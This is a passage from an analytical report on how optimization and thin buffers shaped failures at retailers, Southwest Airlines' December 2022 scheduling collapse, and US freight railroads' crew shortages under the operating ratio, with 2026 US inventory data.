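When a planner replaces the software's forecast, the typical error grows by 50 percent in ordinary times but falls by half after the change. Combining the two forecasts does better than using either alone in both cases, but the company has to recognize which situation it is in. Combining them helps much less if the planner and the software are wrong for the same reason, as may have happened at Target.

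Amazon tested its ordering algorithms against human buyers before relying on them. In randomized trials over several months, people managed some products and the algorithms managed others. Staff could override the algorithms but rarely did. Around 2014 Amazon fully automated some categories, and Amazon Science reports, without giving figures, that products were in stock more often and costs fell. The trials took place years before the pandemic.

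At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there and found that some of the managers' changes improved results and others harmed them.

Human checks are more clearly useful for catching absurd outputs. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite pricing software that raised a textbook's price to $23 million by tracking competitors' prices, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny, which lost small sellers up to £100,000. A person with no special knowledge of the market could have stopped either error.

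None of these experiments tested a decision like Amazon's in March 2020, when managers changed which products could use scarce warehouse capacity. That decision set priorities among products, so its value did not depend on whether managers could forecast demand for any one product better than the software.

### The four questions

Amazon built its buying systems to minimize expected cost. Target and Walmart haven't disclosed enough to show what their software minimized or how often buyers followed its recommendations. In 2022 both companies also had the simpler goal of keeping products in stock after two years of shortages.

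Amazon in 2020 and Target in 2022 both lacked a buffer of spare warehouse capacity. Amazon could not receive all the goods its customers wanted, and Target had little room for surplus stock. Neither case is evidence that optimization removed this capacity. Both companies had grown very quickly, and Target attributed its lack of space to that growth. The retailers had increased their buffer of stock in 2022, but much of what they added was goods that customers no longer wanted.

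Some of Target's losses came from a shortage of space, because with more space it could have sold furniture and appliances more slowly at better prices. Seasonal clothes would have lost value anyway, and extra space would not have reduced fuel or freight costs.

No good comparison exists with retailers that relied less on optimization. Walmart's profits fell much less than Target's, but Walmart sells far more food, and there is no public evidence that its ordering was less automated. The experiments on overrides suggest that having people make ordinary decisions again would have lowered profits in normal years. The case against optimization is therefore weaker in retail than in car making, where Toyota faced the same shortage as its rivals but had a larger reserve.

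## Southwest Airlines' scheduling collapse in December 2022

In late December 2022, Southwest Airlines' scheduling collapsed, and the airline canceled nearly 17,000 flights and stranded about two million passengers. The trouble began with Winter Storm Elliott, which disrupted airlines across the United States. The others recovered within days, but Southwest could not match the aircraft, pilots and flight attendants it had ready to fly. Its executives and pilots have disclosed far more about the software involved than the retailers did about theirs.

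### Aircraft, passengers and crews

Repairing a disrupted schedule, which airlines call recovery, involves three linked problems. Each aircraft must be at the right airport, with enough time to unload, refuel and board. Passengers need seats and enough time to make their connections. Crews must have the right qualifications, stay within their hour limits, and finish at their home base.

Airlines have historically solved these problems separately, according to *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026). One program might assign the aircraft and another then assign crews to them, leaving staff to find and fix the conflicts by hand.

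For example, a storm might leave only two aircraft in Dallas when three flights are due to depart at the same time. Of the two available crews, one might be legally able to work five more hours and the other only two.

| Flight | Passengers | Working time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 4 hours |
| B | 140 | 3 hours |
| C | 60 | 1.5 hours |

A program that accounts for only aircraft and passengers will fly A and B and cancel C, which strands 60 people. But the second crew can't legally work either flight, so the plan can't be staffed. If a crew program then has to work within this plan, it keeps A and drops B, which strands 200 people and leaves an aircraft and a crew idle in Dallas. A program that solved both problems together would fly A and C and strand 140.

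Researchers recognized the difficulty long before 2022. *Rerouting Aircraft for Airline Recovery* presents a model that minimizes the cost of rerouting and canceling flights, then revises it to limit the disruption to crews and passengers. Peng and Li (2025) write in *RecovAir* that most airline schedulers expect a good solution within one or two minutes, and that most published methods are too slow even for fleets of fewer than 100 aircraft. Researchers also tend to test a method on one fixed snapshot of a disruption, although conditions keep changing during a real storm.

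### Baker and SkySolver

Southwest's dispatch superintendents decide which flights to delay or cancel. Working out a single solution by hand could take hours, so some of them built a tool with the company's software developers and named it Baker, after a colleague who had died. Southwest began using it in November 2015.

Baker worked well in ordinary disruptions. FICO (2017), which supplied its optimization software, reported that on-time performance on disrupted days was 10 to 15 percent higher than in similar past events. Deloitte's *Southwest Airlines Baker Group* credits the group with a 2.11 percent improvement across all flights and 900 fewer cancellations than in a similar earlier period. The number of customers delayed by two hours or more fell by 95 percent over two years. Passengers had often learned of a cancellation two hours or less before departure, but by the end of 2016 some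 got ten hours' notice.

These figures may overstate the tool's contribution because they compare different storms in different years, and because FICO published its figures when it gave Baker an award.

According to Deloitte, the group cared most about on-time performance, the cancellation rate and the share of passengers who reached their destination. None of these measures includes crews whose schedules a cancellation disrupted. FICO still called Baker "integrated" and reported that crew changes had declined. But Casey Murray, the president of the pilots' union, told the Senate that Baker had "minimal crew programming" and did not effectively account for crew requirements (*Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray*, 2023). Both descriptions could be accurate if Baker estimated the effects on crews without checking that a legal crew plan existed.

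Southwest reassigned the crews with a second program, SkySolver, a customized version of a General Electric product that several airlines used. It produced separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants. The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022) reports that SkySolver had handled recent hurricanes and snowstorms but was nearing the end of its life. Pilots had long complained that it gave them roundabout routes when they were deadheading, or flying as passengers to reach their next flight. It could also only plan for future departures, so if a flight's departure time passed before anyone dealt with its missing crew, staff had to sort out the consequences themselves.

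### From December 20 to December 30

On Tuesday, December 20, managers told the union that Chicago's Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights. They believed they had plenty of time to process the cancellations. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, chief operating officer Watterson (2023) testified that Southwest had canceled flights in advance, as it usually does before large storms, to reduce its schedule to a level it could handle.

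The weather was worse than forecast. In Denver on Wednesday night, the temperature was −8°F, with heavy snow and quarter-mile visibility. Southwest had too little de-icing equipment, and the cold affected jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. The airline canceled almost all its Denver flights from Wednesday evening to Friday morning, and almost all its Midway flights from midday Thursday through Friday.

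A quarter of Southwest's flight crews were based at those two airports. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights across the network, so when a crew could not leave Denver on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights from other cities also lacked a crew.

By Thursday morning schedulers had built crew plans to deal with the delays, but a wave of late cancellations then forced them to start again. Watterson said communication between the operations center, the airports and the crew schedulers had deteriorated. Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before departure, but it was canceling them frequently and at short notice. On Friday, according to Murray, Baker produced a recovery plan that did not fit the available crews, and SkySolver's separate solutions could contradict it.

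Peng and Li write that the crew solver could not produce workable plans before its inputs changed. The wait for a usable plan can grow much faster than the number of cancellations. Suppose a crew plan takes half an hour to compute and put into effect, and any cancellation in that time forces schedulers to start over. If cancellations arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the average wait in hours is

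(e^(λ/2) − 1) / λ.

| Late cancellations per hour | Average wait for a usable plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 minutes |
| 6 | 3.2 hours |
| 12 | 33.5 hours |

If managers instead announced all 12 cancellations together at the start of each hour, the plan would be ready in 30 minutes and stay valid for the next 30. The problem is less severe at a real airline than in the table, because one cancellation rarely invalidates the plan for every crew. But the table helps explain why the timing of Southwest's cancellations could matter as much as their number.

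Over the weekend, crew schedulers told dispatchers they could not handle any more inquiries. They had fallen behind in recording changes to crews' assignments, and without current records SkySolver could not reassign anyone. Staff searched for crews and matched them to flights by hand. Some crew members waited on hold for eight hours or more, and some had no hotel room, which made it harder to get the rest they needed before flying again.

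Southwest usually kept flying through a storm and expected to be running reasonably well by the third or fourth day. On Sunday afternoon its executives thought the worst might be over. But aircraft waiting at gates for crews threatened to block arriving flights at several key airports. To avoid that, managers canceled more flights, which undid the crew plans again.

On Monday, December 26, Southwest gave up on this approach and decided to cut the schedule by about two-thirds for three days. This left about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000 (Southwest Airlines, 2023). The airline used the time to move crews and aircraft into position, partly on flights without passengers. Murray objected to how it chose which flights to cancel. Staff canceled flights they considered uncrewed, but nearly all of these still had a captain and a first officer assigned.

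Southwest returned to a full schedule on December 30 with few problems, which it could not have done if it had been seriously short of aircraft or crews. During the collapse, between 1,000 and more than 2,500 of its pilots were deadheading (flying as passengers to reposition) each day.

### Cancellations, costs and the federal penalty

Murray counted 16,700 canceled flights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives 16,900, which covers December 21 to 31 according to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*. The two counts may cover slightly different dates. Southwest also flew 517 empty flights, many on routes where it had just canceled passengers' flights.

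Southwest first put the cost at around $825 million, including about $425 million in lost revenue, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023). Murray's figure is $820 million. Southwest Airlines' *1st Quarter 2023 Financial Results* (2023) added about $325 million in revenue lost in early 2023, as customers canceled return trips and made fewer bookings. The total was therefore more than $1.1 billion.

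The U.S. Department of Transportation's $140 million penalty against Southwest was 30 times larger than any previous one for breaking airline consumer protection rules, but most of it was not a cash fine. The department credited the airline with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to affected passengers and $72 million for a $90 million voucher program for future passengers. Southwest had to pay the remaining $35 million in cash, but the department's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million in recognition of the airline's spending on its operations center, reducing the cash payment to $24 million.

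The U.S. Department of Transportation penalized Southwest for jammed phone lines, missing flight notices and slow refunds. It closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding, so the penalty doesn't establish what caused the collapse.

### Storm, network or software

Murray blamed poor preparation for the storm, outdated technology and processes for managing crews, and years of bad leadership. The chief executive, Bob Jordan, denied that technology was the cause. In Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation* (2023), he said a "weather event" grew into a problem with routing crews and aircraft, which then overwhelmed the technology.

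On December 26, Watterson told employees that Southwest had aircraft available but that its technology could not handle matching crews to them. In February he shifted his emphasis, telling the Senate that the root cause was a lack of winter resilience, though he conceded that the crew software "had a particular fault" (transcript in U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023).

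The storm and the shortage of winter equipment mainly explain how the disruption began, but the failure to reassign crews explains most of its size. Other airlines were back to normal after December 23, while the daily figures in *2022 Southwest Airlines scheduling crisis*, a Wikipedia article, put only about 2,650 of Southwest's cancellations, roughly a sixth of the total, on December 21 to 23. Bad weather also caused some of the later cancellations, because the storm moved east.

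Managers' decision to keep flying also added to the number of cancellations. The three-day schedule cut accounts for about 7,500 of them. If Southwest had made that cut on December 24, the total might have been about 10,000. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the cut would have worked as well before the storm had passed.

Murray pointed out that other airlines used the same General Electric product during the storm without trouble, and took this as evidence that Southwest's own practices and patchwork of systems were at fault. But the other airlines may have had fewer late cancellations. Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here* notes that the runways at O'Hare, where United has its Chicago hub, suited the wind that day much better than Midway's probably did. The product also seems to have lacked a needed function. Southwest says the vendor has since developed one to help "us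 and other airlines" work through a backlog of broken crew schedules.

Some observers blamed the route network. Southwest's aircraft generally fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub, which keeps planes and crews busy but can make a local problem hard to contain. Murray and Jordan disagreed on most other points, but both denied that the network needed to change.

### Warnings that managers had received

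The union says it had warned the company since 2014 that its crew scheduling technology and processes were failing. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida left Southwest unable to manage its crews, and it canceled more than 2,200 flights at a cost of $75 million. The airline had added 18 cities in 16 months during the pandemic, and in November 2022 Jordan told reporters that its growth "got ahead of the tools that we have".

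According to MarketBeat, Watterson told investors in January 2023 that Southwest had begun work on network recovery before the collapse, though the airline had not planned to deliver it that year. Much of its earlier technology spending had gone to systems for customers, such as a $500 million reservation system.

Southwest's results in ordinary periods gave managers little reason to hurry. Over Thanksgiving, the airline canceled only about 70 of 26,000 flights. That figure is almost no guide to how fast an airline can fix thousands of broken crew schedules, because it never has to do so in a normal week.

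### Repairs and a change of priorities

Southwest began using the crew software fix in February 2023. It also trained other employees to help crew schedulers in an emergency, set clearer thresholds for escalating problems, and put network planning and daily operations under one senior leader. For winter, it bought 200 more engine covers. By September it had added four de-icing stations and 60 percent more trucks, according to Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO says they're ready for winter after last December's meltdown* (2023).

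The company later spent $112.4 million on its operations center, including optimizers that help aircraft and crews recover from disruptions. Its priorities also seem to have changed. In 2022 its managers had kept flying in the hope that the network would recover. Southwest Airlines' *2025 NCF Briefing* (2025), a presentation hosted by the Federal Aviation Administration, calls the crew network the "most restrictive" and says that the airline must not finish one day's flights if doing so would harm operations on the days after.

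The Department of Transportation credits the investments with moving Southwest from sixth to third among the ten largest airlines for on-time performance, and from eighth to third for completed flights, between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025. These rankings are weak evidence that the airline could now handle another storm like Elliott, because they mostly reflect ordinary days. Southwest also ranked third for on-time performance in January 2023, the month after the collapse and before it had made most of the repairs.

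### The joint system at Lufthansa

In 2019 Lufthansa and Google began building a system that accounts for aircraft, passengers and crews together. One solver repairs disruptions within minutes. A second runs when operations are calmer, often overnight, and improves the assignments left by hurried repairs.

The disruption solver works from a list of options for each flight, such as different departure times and aircraft types. Separate programs for aircraft, passengers and crews each produce a plan from these options. The solver then adjusts the cost attached to each option and runs the programs again. It accepts a combined plan only if all three programs use the same options. It can cancel any flight that has not yet departed, so it always has a feasible plan to fall back on.

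The overnight solver first finds a low-cost aircraft plan, and a second program checks whether a legal crew plan exists for it. If not, the solver rules out that aircraft plan and looks for another. In the Dallas example, the solver would reject flying A and B and try A and C. Ruling out plans one at a time is slow, so the solver begins with plans close to the existing schedule, which are more likely to have a legal crew plan.

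Davies and colleagues also had to build a buffer into the schedule by adding a penalty for short gaps between flights to the objective. Without it, they write, the best plan would "inevitably pack the most efficient aircraft's schedule as full as possible". The penalty favors schedules with a few spare minutes between most flights and occasional gaps long enough for an aircraft to take over another's flights.

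By January 2025 the overnight solver had saved SWISS, Lufthansa's Swiss subsidiary, 8.5 million Swiss francs in operating costs over three years and avoided 14.7 kilotons of carbon dioxide. Staff accepted 222,714 of the system's suggestions, which made up 26 percent of all their schedule changes. Davies and colleagues expect savings of €30 million a year once every airline in the group uses the system.

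There is much less evidence about disruptions. The overnight solver produced the vast majority of the savings, largely by assigning aircraft that burn less fuel. The passenger program went into service only in February 2025. In one incident shortly before the official launch, the system found a plan more than $200,000 cheaper than one from a controller with over a decade's experience, but that comparison used the system's own cost estimates. Davies and colleagues did not measure whether schedules had become more robust, and relied mainly on staff feedback. SWISS also operates fewer than 250 flights a day, a small fraction of Southwest's schedule.

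A joint solver would probably have helped Southwest most on December 22 and 23, while the airline still had a fair idea of where its crews were. By Christmas Eve its records were out of date, so the solver would have started from the wrong positions. Supplying accurate data was also most of the work at Lufthansa, where about 20 developers spent four years on data and user interfaces and five people built the solvers.

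### The four questions

Southwest used two solvers to optimize its recovery plans, but the measures that Baker's developers considered most important did not cover crews. According to Murray, managers also used up reserve pilots during the storm before offering overtime because it was cheaper, though he doubted that a different choice would have changed the outcome.

Southwest lacked two buffers: enough winter equipment and the capacity to reassign many crews at short notice. There is no evidence that optimization removed either one. The airline had outgrown its equipment and its scheduling tools, and had been slow to replace the tools despite repeated warnings. It had enough staff, with more employees per aircraft than ever before.

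The gap in crew scheduling contributed to much of the damage. The shortage of winter equipment was most harmful in the first three days, when Southwest canceled far fewer flights than it did afterward.

The collapse is better evidence against optimizing aircraft and crews separately, and against relying on a solver without enough staff to take over when its data are out of date, than against optimization itself. Other airlines recovered faster, but some used the same crew software, and nothing suggests that they relied less on optimization. Southwest itself handled ordinary storms better with Baker than it had without it.

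## American freight railroads and the operating ratio

The four largest American freight railroads had too few crews earlier in 2022, unlike Southwest, which had enough that December but lost track of them. BNSF, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific had all reduced their workforces over the previous decade. When freight recovered from the first months of the pandemic, trains stood waiting for crews, and customers complained of late cars and missed pickups.

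In April 2022 the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railroads' rates and service, summoned railroad executives to a public hearing on freight service problems. In the board's notice, *STB Issues Hearing Notice for Urgent Issues in Freight Rail Service* (2022), chairman Martin Oberman blamed the problems on the large railroads' efforts to lower their operating ratios. Those railroads had cut 29 percent of their workforce, about 45,000 people, in six years.

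### What the operating ratio counts

The operating ratio is a company's operating expenses divided by its operating revenue. A railroad that spends 62 cents to earn a dollar of revenue has a ratio of 62 percent, and a lower ratio means it keeps more of each dollar. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Information on Precision-Scheduled Railroading* (2022), the average ratio of the largest railroads fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 62 percent in 2021, and some companies set a goal of 60 percent.

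Alan Shaw, then chief executive of Norfolk Southern, gave investors an example of how a staff cut affects the ratio, according to the transcript in FactSet's *Norfolk Southern Corp. (NSC) Investor Day* (2022). If the company furloughed (temporarily laid off) 375 of its 7,500 engineers and conductors in a downturn, it would save about $35 million over a year and lower the ratio by 0.3 percentage points.

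When freight returns, fewer than half of those workers come back, so the company has to hire about 200 conductors at $50,000 each. The company also spends an extra $40 million a quarter because its network is slow, and it misses about 5 percent of its traffic, worth $600 million in revenue.

Stephens (2023), in *Norfolk Southern CEO Alan Shaw's winning formula*, adds these amounts up to $770 million. That total overstates the loss, because carrying the missing freight would also have cost money. The table applies Shaw's figures to a railroad with $12 billion in revenue and an operating ratio of 62 percent, and assumes that the missing freight would have earned the average margin. In the last row, the railroad instead drops customers who pay it $100 million and cost $80 million to serve.

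| | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating income | Operating ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff, good service | $12.00 billion | $7.44 billion | $4.56 billion | 62.0% |
| Year of the furlough | $12.00 billion | $7.41 billion | $4.60 billion | 61.7% |
| Year of poor service | $11.40 billion | $7.24 billion | $4.16 billion | 63.5% |
| Low-margin customers dropped | $11.90 billion | $7.36 billion | $4.54 billion | 61.8% |

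A year of poor service costs the railroad about $400 million in profit, more than eleven times what the furlough saves. On these numbers, the furlough is worthwhile only if the chance of it causing such a year is below about 9 percent. But the saving is certain and immediate, and any loss would come later.

The ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. It rises in the bad year only because of the extra costs. The missing freight accounts for more than half of the lost profit but leaves the ratio unchanged, because revenue and expenses fall in the same proportion. Dropping the low-margin customers improves the ratio, although it lowers profit by $20 million.

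None of these figures includes what customers lose. If late materials close a factory for a day, the factory bears the cost. The railroad may not even lose the factory's business, because many customers have no practical alternative. Some told GAO that their railroad delivered more cars at once than they could unload, then charged them for returning the cars late. Those fees count as revenue, so they slightly improve the ratio.

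### Precision scheduled railroading

Traditionally, railroads often held a train until it had enough cars. In precision scheduled railroading, trains leave on a fixed schedule and cars take simpler routes with fewer stops in yards, so the railroad can move the same freight with fewer locomotives and people. One railroad described it as "eliminating every unnecessary step, every unproductive asset, every extra mile".

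E. Hunter Harrison, an executive who ran several railroads, developed the method. A large railroad first adopted it in 1998, and by 2019 all of the seven largest railroads except BNSF reported using it.

GAO gives figures for the changes that railroads, unions and customers associate with the method. Between 2011 and 2021, the seven companies' workforce fell by 28 percent, from nearly 159,000 to just under 115,000, while freight traffic, measured by weight and distance, fell by 11 percent. Spending on yards fell by 27 percent. At one railroad, the share of trains longer than 10,000 feet rose from under 3 percent in 2017 to more than 25 percent in 2021.

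Longer trains need fewer crews, but many are too long for the available tracks. Matt Brukart, a union official and yardmaster at BNSF, testified that his yard had to assemble a 10,000-foot train from three separate tracks, which took about three hours. Meanwhile, other trains could not enter the yard, and three to six of their crews would reach the legal limit on working hours. BNSF had not adopted precision scheduled railroading, so the problem was not limited to railroads that had.

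Managers and investors did most of the optimizing. Rick Paterson, a railroad analyst at the investment bank Loop Capital, told the hearing that when investors ask where the ratio is heading, "the only acceptable answer is lower". GAO's figures imply that, before adjusting for inflation, lower spending accounts for roughly four of the 11 points by which the ratio fell after 2011, and higher revenue on less freight accounts for the rest. Railroads had been raising prices faster than inflation since 2004, according to Paterson (2024).

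Software played a smaller part. A union leader testified that, to save fuel, railroads were telling crews not to exceed 40 miles per hour, and that programs such as Trip Optimizer, which controls a locomotive's power, also slowed trains. Railroad officials reply in Trains' *Federal regulators order railroads to provide more service data, recovery plans* that the program saves fuel without clogging the network because it is linked to the dispatching systems. If the union is right, the software made the crew shortage worse by using up crews' working hours. But there is no evidence that software determined how many people the railroads employed.

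### The service crisis of 2022

A crew shortage tends to make itself worse, as Paterson explained in the Surface Transportation Board's hearing transcript, *Urgent Issues in Freight Rail Service* (2022). When trains slow down, each crew moves less freight in a day, so the railroad needs more crews. Suppose a railroad has the 1,000 crews it needs, then loses 50, which slows its trains by 5 percent. It now needs about 1,053 crews and has 950, so the shortage has roughly doubled. Finding, hiring and training a conductor takes about six months, and Paterson said recovery usually takes a year.

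This happened to Norfolk Southern in 2021. In September, more workers than expected began leaving in the South, and by the third week of October cars were stuck in the company's yard in Birmingham, Alabama. By March 2022 the company employed 4 percent more train crew than before, but its trains were 12 percent slower. Paterson estimated it might need another 600 people.

In May the Surface Transportation Board ordered the four railroads to produce recovery plans and report regularly on their service. The table uses figures from the Board's follow-up decision in October. The fall figures are four-week averages, and the June figures cover one week. Each railroad defines local service differently, so that measure is useful only for tracking one railroad over time.

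| | Fall 2019 | June 2022 | Fall 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train speed (miles per hour)** | | | |
| BNSF | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.6 |
| CSX | 25.4 | 21.1 | 25.7 |
| Norfolk Southern | 22.6 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| **Hours a car spends in a yard** | | | |
| BNSF | 27.8 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| CSX | 17.4 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| Norfolk Southern | 18.1 | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| **Local service completed as planned** | | | |
| BNSF | 89% | 88% | 88% |
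| CSX | 90% | 77% | 83% |
| Norfolk Southern | 85% | 72% | 73% |

Union Pacific measures speed by how far its cars travel in a day. They covered 186 miles a day in June 2022, down from 221 in the late summer and fall of 2019.

In 2019, CSX and Norfolk Southern moved cars through their yards much faster than BNSF did, which supports the claim that precision scheduled railroading is efficient in normal conditions. By June 2022, the two railroads had lost almost all of that advantage. BNSF's yard times and train speeds had not worsened, but an average of 188 BNSF trains stood waiting each day, up from 49 in the fall of 2019.

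In May 2022, more than half of the cars in Norfolk Southern's mixed-freight trains arrived over 24 hours late, as did more than a third of Union Pacific's grain and ethanol trains. At BNSF and Union Pacific, about 10 percent of crews ran out of legal working hours and had to be replaced, twice the usual rate.

Grain companies told the board that trip times had doubled. Other customers told GAO that unreliable service had shut down production or forced them to use trucks, which cost more. One coal power plant switched to natural gas in 2021, partly because its coal had not arrived.

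### Job cuts or a shortage of workers

The railroads told the board that the main cause was a shortage of labor. They had furloughed workers when demand dropped suddenly in spring 2020, and then demand surged within months. From mid-2021 they, like most American employers, were hiring in an unusually tight labor market. In December 2022 Shaw said that about a quarter of Norfolk Southern's crew locations still had too few people.

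This reply is compatible with Oberman's explanation, because a railroad that furloughs crews whenever traffic falls must be able to rehire quickly, and in 2021 such railroads could not. Union leaders also testified that the railroads had cut their extra boards, the lists of workers who fill in for absent colleagues, and had chosen not to use existing agreements for keeping workers available during slow periods.

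The board's officials told GAO that the effect of precision scheduled railroading on service was unclear, and that their data might not settle the question. But they thought the pursuit of efficiency may have made it harder for railroads to recover from the pandemic. No study appears to have separated the effects of the job cuts from those of the labor market.

Canadian National and Kansas City Southern both used precision scheduled railroading but kept their American workforces steady or slightly larger between 2011 and 2021. Paterson rated Kansas City Southern's network the best performer from the summer of 2021 until early 2022, when congestion on the larger railroads it connects with slowed its trains too. Floods and winter weather had disrupted Canadian National's network, but few of its trains in the United States were waiting for crews.

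Paterson concluded that the number of crews in each district mattered more than whether a railroad used the method. The comparison is rough because both companies' American networks are much smaller and simpler than those of the big four.

### Norfolk Southern's spare crews

In December 2022 Shaw promised to break the cycle by keeping most of Norfolk Southern's surplus crews in future downturns and using the time to train conductors as engineers and teach engineers new routes. The railroad would still furlough workers in a long recession, but would pay them incentives to return. Stephens (2022) reported in *Norfolk Southern says reliable, resilient service will lead to long-term volume growth* that the company had also dropped its operating ratio target.

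In early 2024, the investment firm Ancora began a campaign to replace Norfolk Southern's management. It proposed Jamie Boychuk, a specialist in precision scheduled railroading, to run operations. Norfolk Southern hired another specialist in the method, John Orr, from a rival railroad, and its management kept control of the company.

According to Paterson, Norfolk Southern won over shareholders only by setting aggressive operating-ratio targets and tying executives' pay to the ratio again. The proxy fight cost $50 million, and hiring Orr cost another $25 million. By Shaw's figures, that would have paid 375 surplus crew members for about two years.

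Norfolk Southern's operating ratio has since risen. The company reported revenue of $3.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Norfolk Southern, 2026). EconoTimes' *Norfolk Southern Reports Record $3.5 Billion Third-Quarter Revenue* (2026) puts the ratio at 67.4 percent, up from 64.6 percent a year earlier, although operating income rose by 5 percent.

Fuel surcharges, which pass higher fuel prices on to customers, added eight percentage points to revenue growth. If the company's fuel costs rose by as much as its surcharge revenue, the ratio without this effect would have been about 65 percent, almost the same as a year earlier. The higher ratio therefore does not mean that the company had restored its spare crews. A change in diesel prices can move the ratio several times as far as Shaw's 375 crew members would.

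Norfolk Southern's experience suggests that a railroad can restore a buffer such as spare crews but will struggle to defend it while investors judge the company by its operating ratio. Spare crews add to the costs reported every quarter but help only when traffic surges or a storm hits. Until then, a rival without them looks better managed. Activist investors had fought four major campaigns since 2008 in an industry of only six large companies, so Norfolk Southern's managers had good reason to take the threat seriously.

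Private ownership offers only partial protection. Berkshire Hathaway owns BNSF, so activists cannot buy the railroad's shares and campaign against its managers. But Oberman warned during the Ancora campaign that BNSF was also cutting jobs, according to SMART Union's *Oberman calls out UP, BNSF for cutting jobs*.

At the 2022 hearing, Paterson outlined a regulatory approach but did not recommend it. Under it, the board could penalize a railroad whose operating ratio fell below a set level unless the railroad had a record of consistent service. Managers could then refuse investors' demands for further cuts without risking their jobs.

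The pressure may also ease by itself as ratios fall. Cutting the ratio by one percentage point raises operating income by 6.7 percent when the ratio is 85 percent, but by only 2.6 percent when it is 62 percent.

Railroads can afford larger buffers. Hedlund (2024), then the board's vice chair, said the largest earned $344 billion between 2010 and 2023 and returned almost $270 billion of it to shareholders.

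### The four questions

The large railroads optimized a single measure of efficiency, the operating ratio. Managers did this largely by hand, under pressure from investors.

The operating ratio led American freight railroads to cut their buffer of spare crews. Some of the lost jobs reflected a long decline in coal traffic, but the workforce shrank much faster than freight did. Canceling furloughs alone would not have been enough, because Norfolk Southern needed about 600 more people in March 2022 and Shaw's example involved only 375.

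Most of the damage came from the shortage of crews, since that is what the railroads themselves blamed. The tight labor market made the shortage worse and would have caused some delays even at a fully staffed railroad.

Railroads that kept more of their staff generally did better. CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut their workforces by 39 percent between 2011 and 2021, and their trains slowed far more than those of BNSF, which cut 9 percent. BNSF still had many trains waiting, and Paterson counted crew shortages there in three of the previous ten years, as many as at CSX. The evidence that a narrow measure caused the damage is stronger here than in the airline or retail cases, but it does not show how much better service would have been without the cuts.

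## Stockpiling since the pandemic and the pressure to cut stock again

Norfolk Southern promised to keep spare crews, then faced investors who judged it by its operating ratio. Firms that built up stock after the pandemic shortages have a similar problem, because a reserve costs money every month and may sit unused for years. In September 2026 American firms held more stock in dollar terms than a year earlier, but less relative to sales. Yet in a worldwide survey the next month, reports of precautionary stockpiling reached a record high.

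### American stocks relative to sales

The inventory-to-sales ratio divides the value of firms' stock at the end of a month by that month's sales. A ratio of 1.33 means their stock equals about 40 days of sales.

American inventories shrank through the 1990s and began to rise again around 2004 in nearly every industry (Horwich 2022). Horwich's Minneapolis Fed article, *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, describes research by the economist Maria Jose Carreras Valle, who links the rise to imports from China. A shipment from China took about 30 days, and in 2019 roughly three-quarters of ships from Asia arrived off schedule. In Carreras Valle's model, cheap Chinese inputs and better technology together explain 61 percent of the earlier fall in stocks of intermediate goods and 34 percent of the later rise.

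Because longer lead times call for more stock, the larger inventories of 2019 don't show that firms were safer than in 2004.

More recently, sales have grown faster than stocks. The table uses the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales, March 2026* (2026).

| | Sales growth over the year | Inventory growth over the year | Ratio, March 2025 | Ratio, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
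| Manufacturers | 5.5% | 1.3% | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Wholesalers | 10.9% | 2.9% | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Retailers | 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| All three | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.38 | 1.32 |

The latest figures, for September 2026, continue the pattern. EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* (2026) gives an overall inventory-to-sales ratio of 1.33, down from 1.42 a year earlier, because sales grew 12.5 percent and inventories only 5.1 percent. To keep the ratio at 1.42, firms would have needed almost $200 billion more stock than the $2.87 trillion they held. The wholesalers' ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.21, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Wholesalers' Inventories Rose in September* (2026).

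Part of the apparent rise in the inventory-to-sales ratio since May may come from the Census Bureau's October revision of its wholesale figures, rather than from firms restocking over the summer. The ratio was 1.28 in May, according to *Total Business* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED data service. The bureau's *Monthly Advance Economic Indicators Report, August 2026* (2026) estimated wholesale stocks at $966 billion, but the September figures imply about $1,006 billion for August.

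Prices also affect the ratio. Suppose a firm sells 100 units a month at $1 and holds 142 units that cost $1 each. If its selling price rises by 7 percent before it replaces any stock at a higher cost, its ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.33, although it still holds 142 units.

Something like this happened in 2026. Monthly factory shipments rose by $15.9 billion between February and April, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Full Report on Manufacturers’ Shipments, Inventories and Orders, April 2026* (2026). About half of the increase came from petroleum and coal products, probably mostly because of higher prices. The ratios are good evidence that American firms as a whole did not build large new reserves relative to sales, but weaker evidence that they cut the quantity of goods they held.

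### Inputs, finished goods and unsold stock

Factories stock inputs in case suppliers deliver late, and finished goods so that they can keep supplying customers if production stops. In April 2026 makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, increased their stocks of materials by 0.6 percent, while their stocks of finished goods fell by 0.7 percent. They may have been stockpiling inputs while customers bought up their products, but changes this small in a single month could have other causes. Among makers of nondurable goods, stocks of materials fell slightly and stocks of finished goods barely changed.

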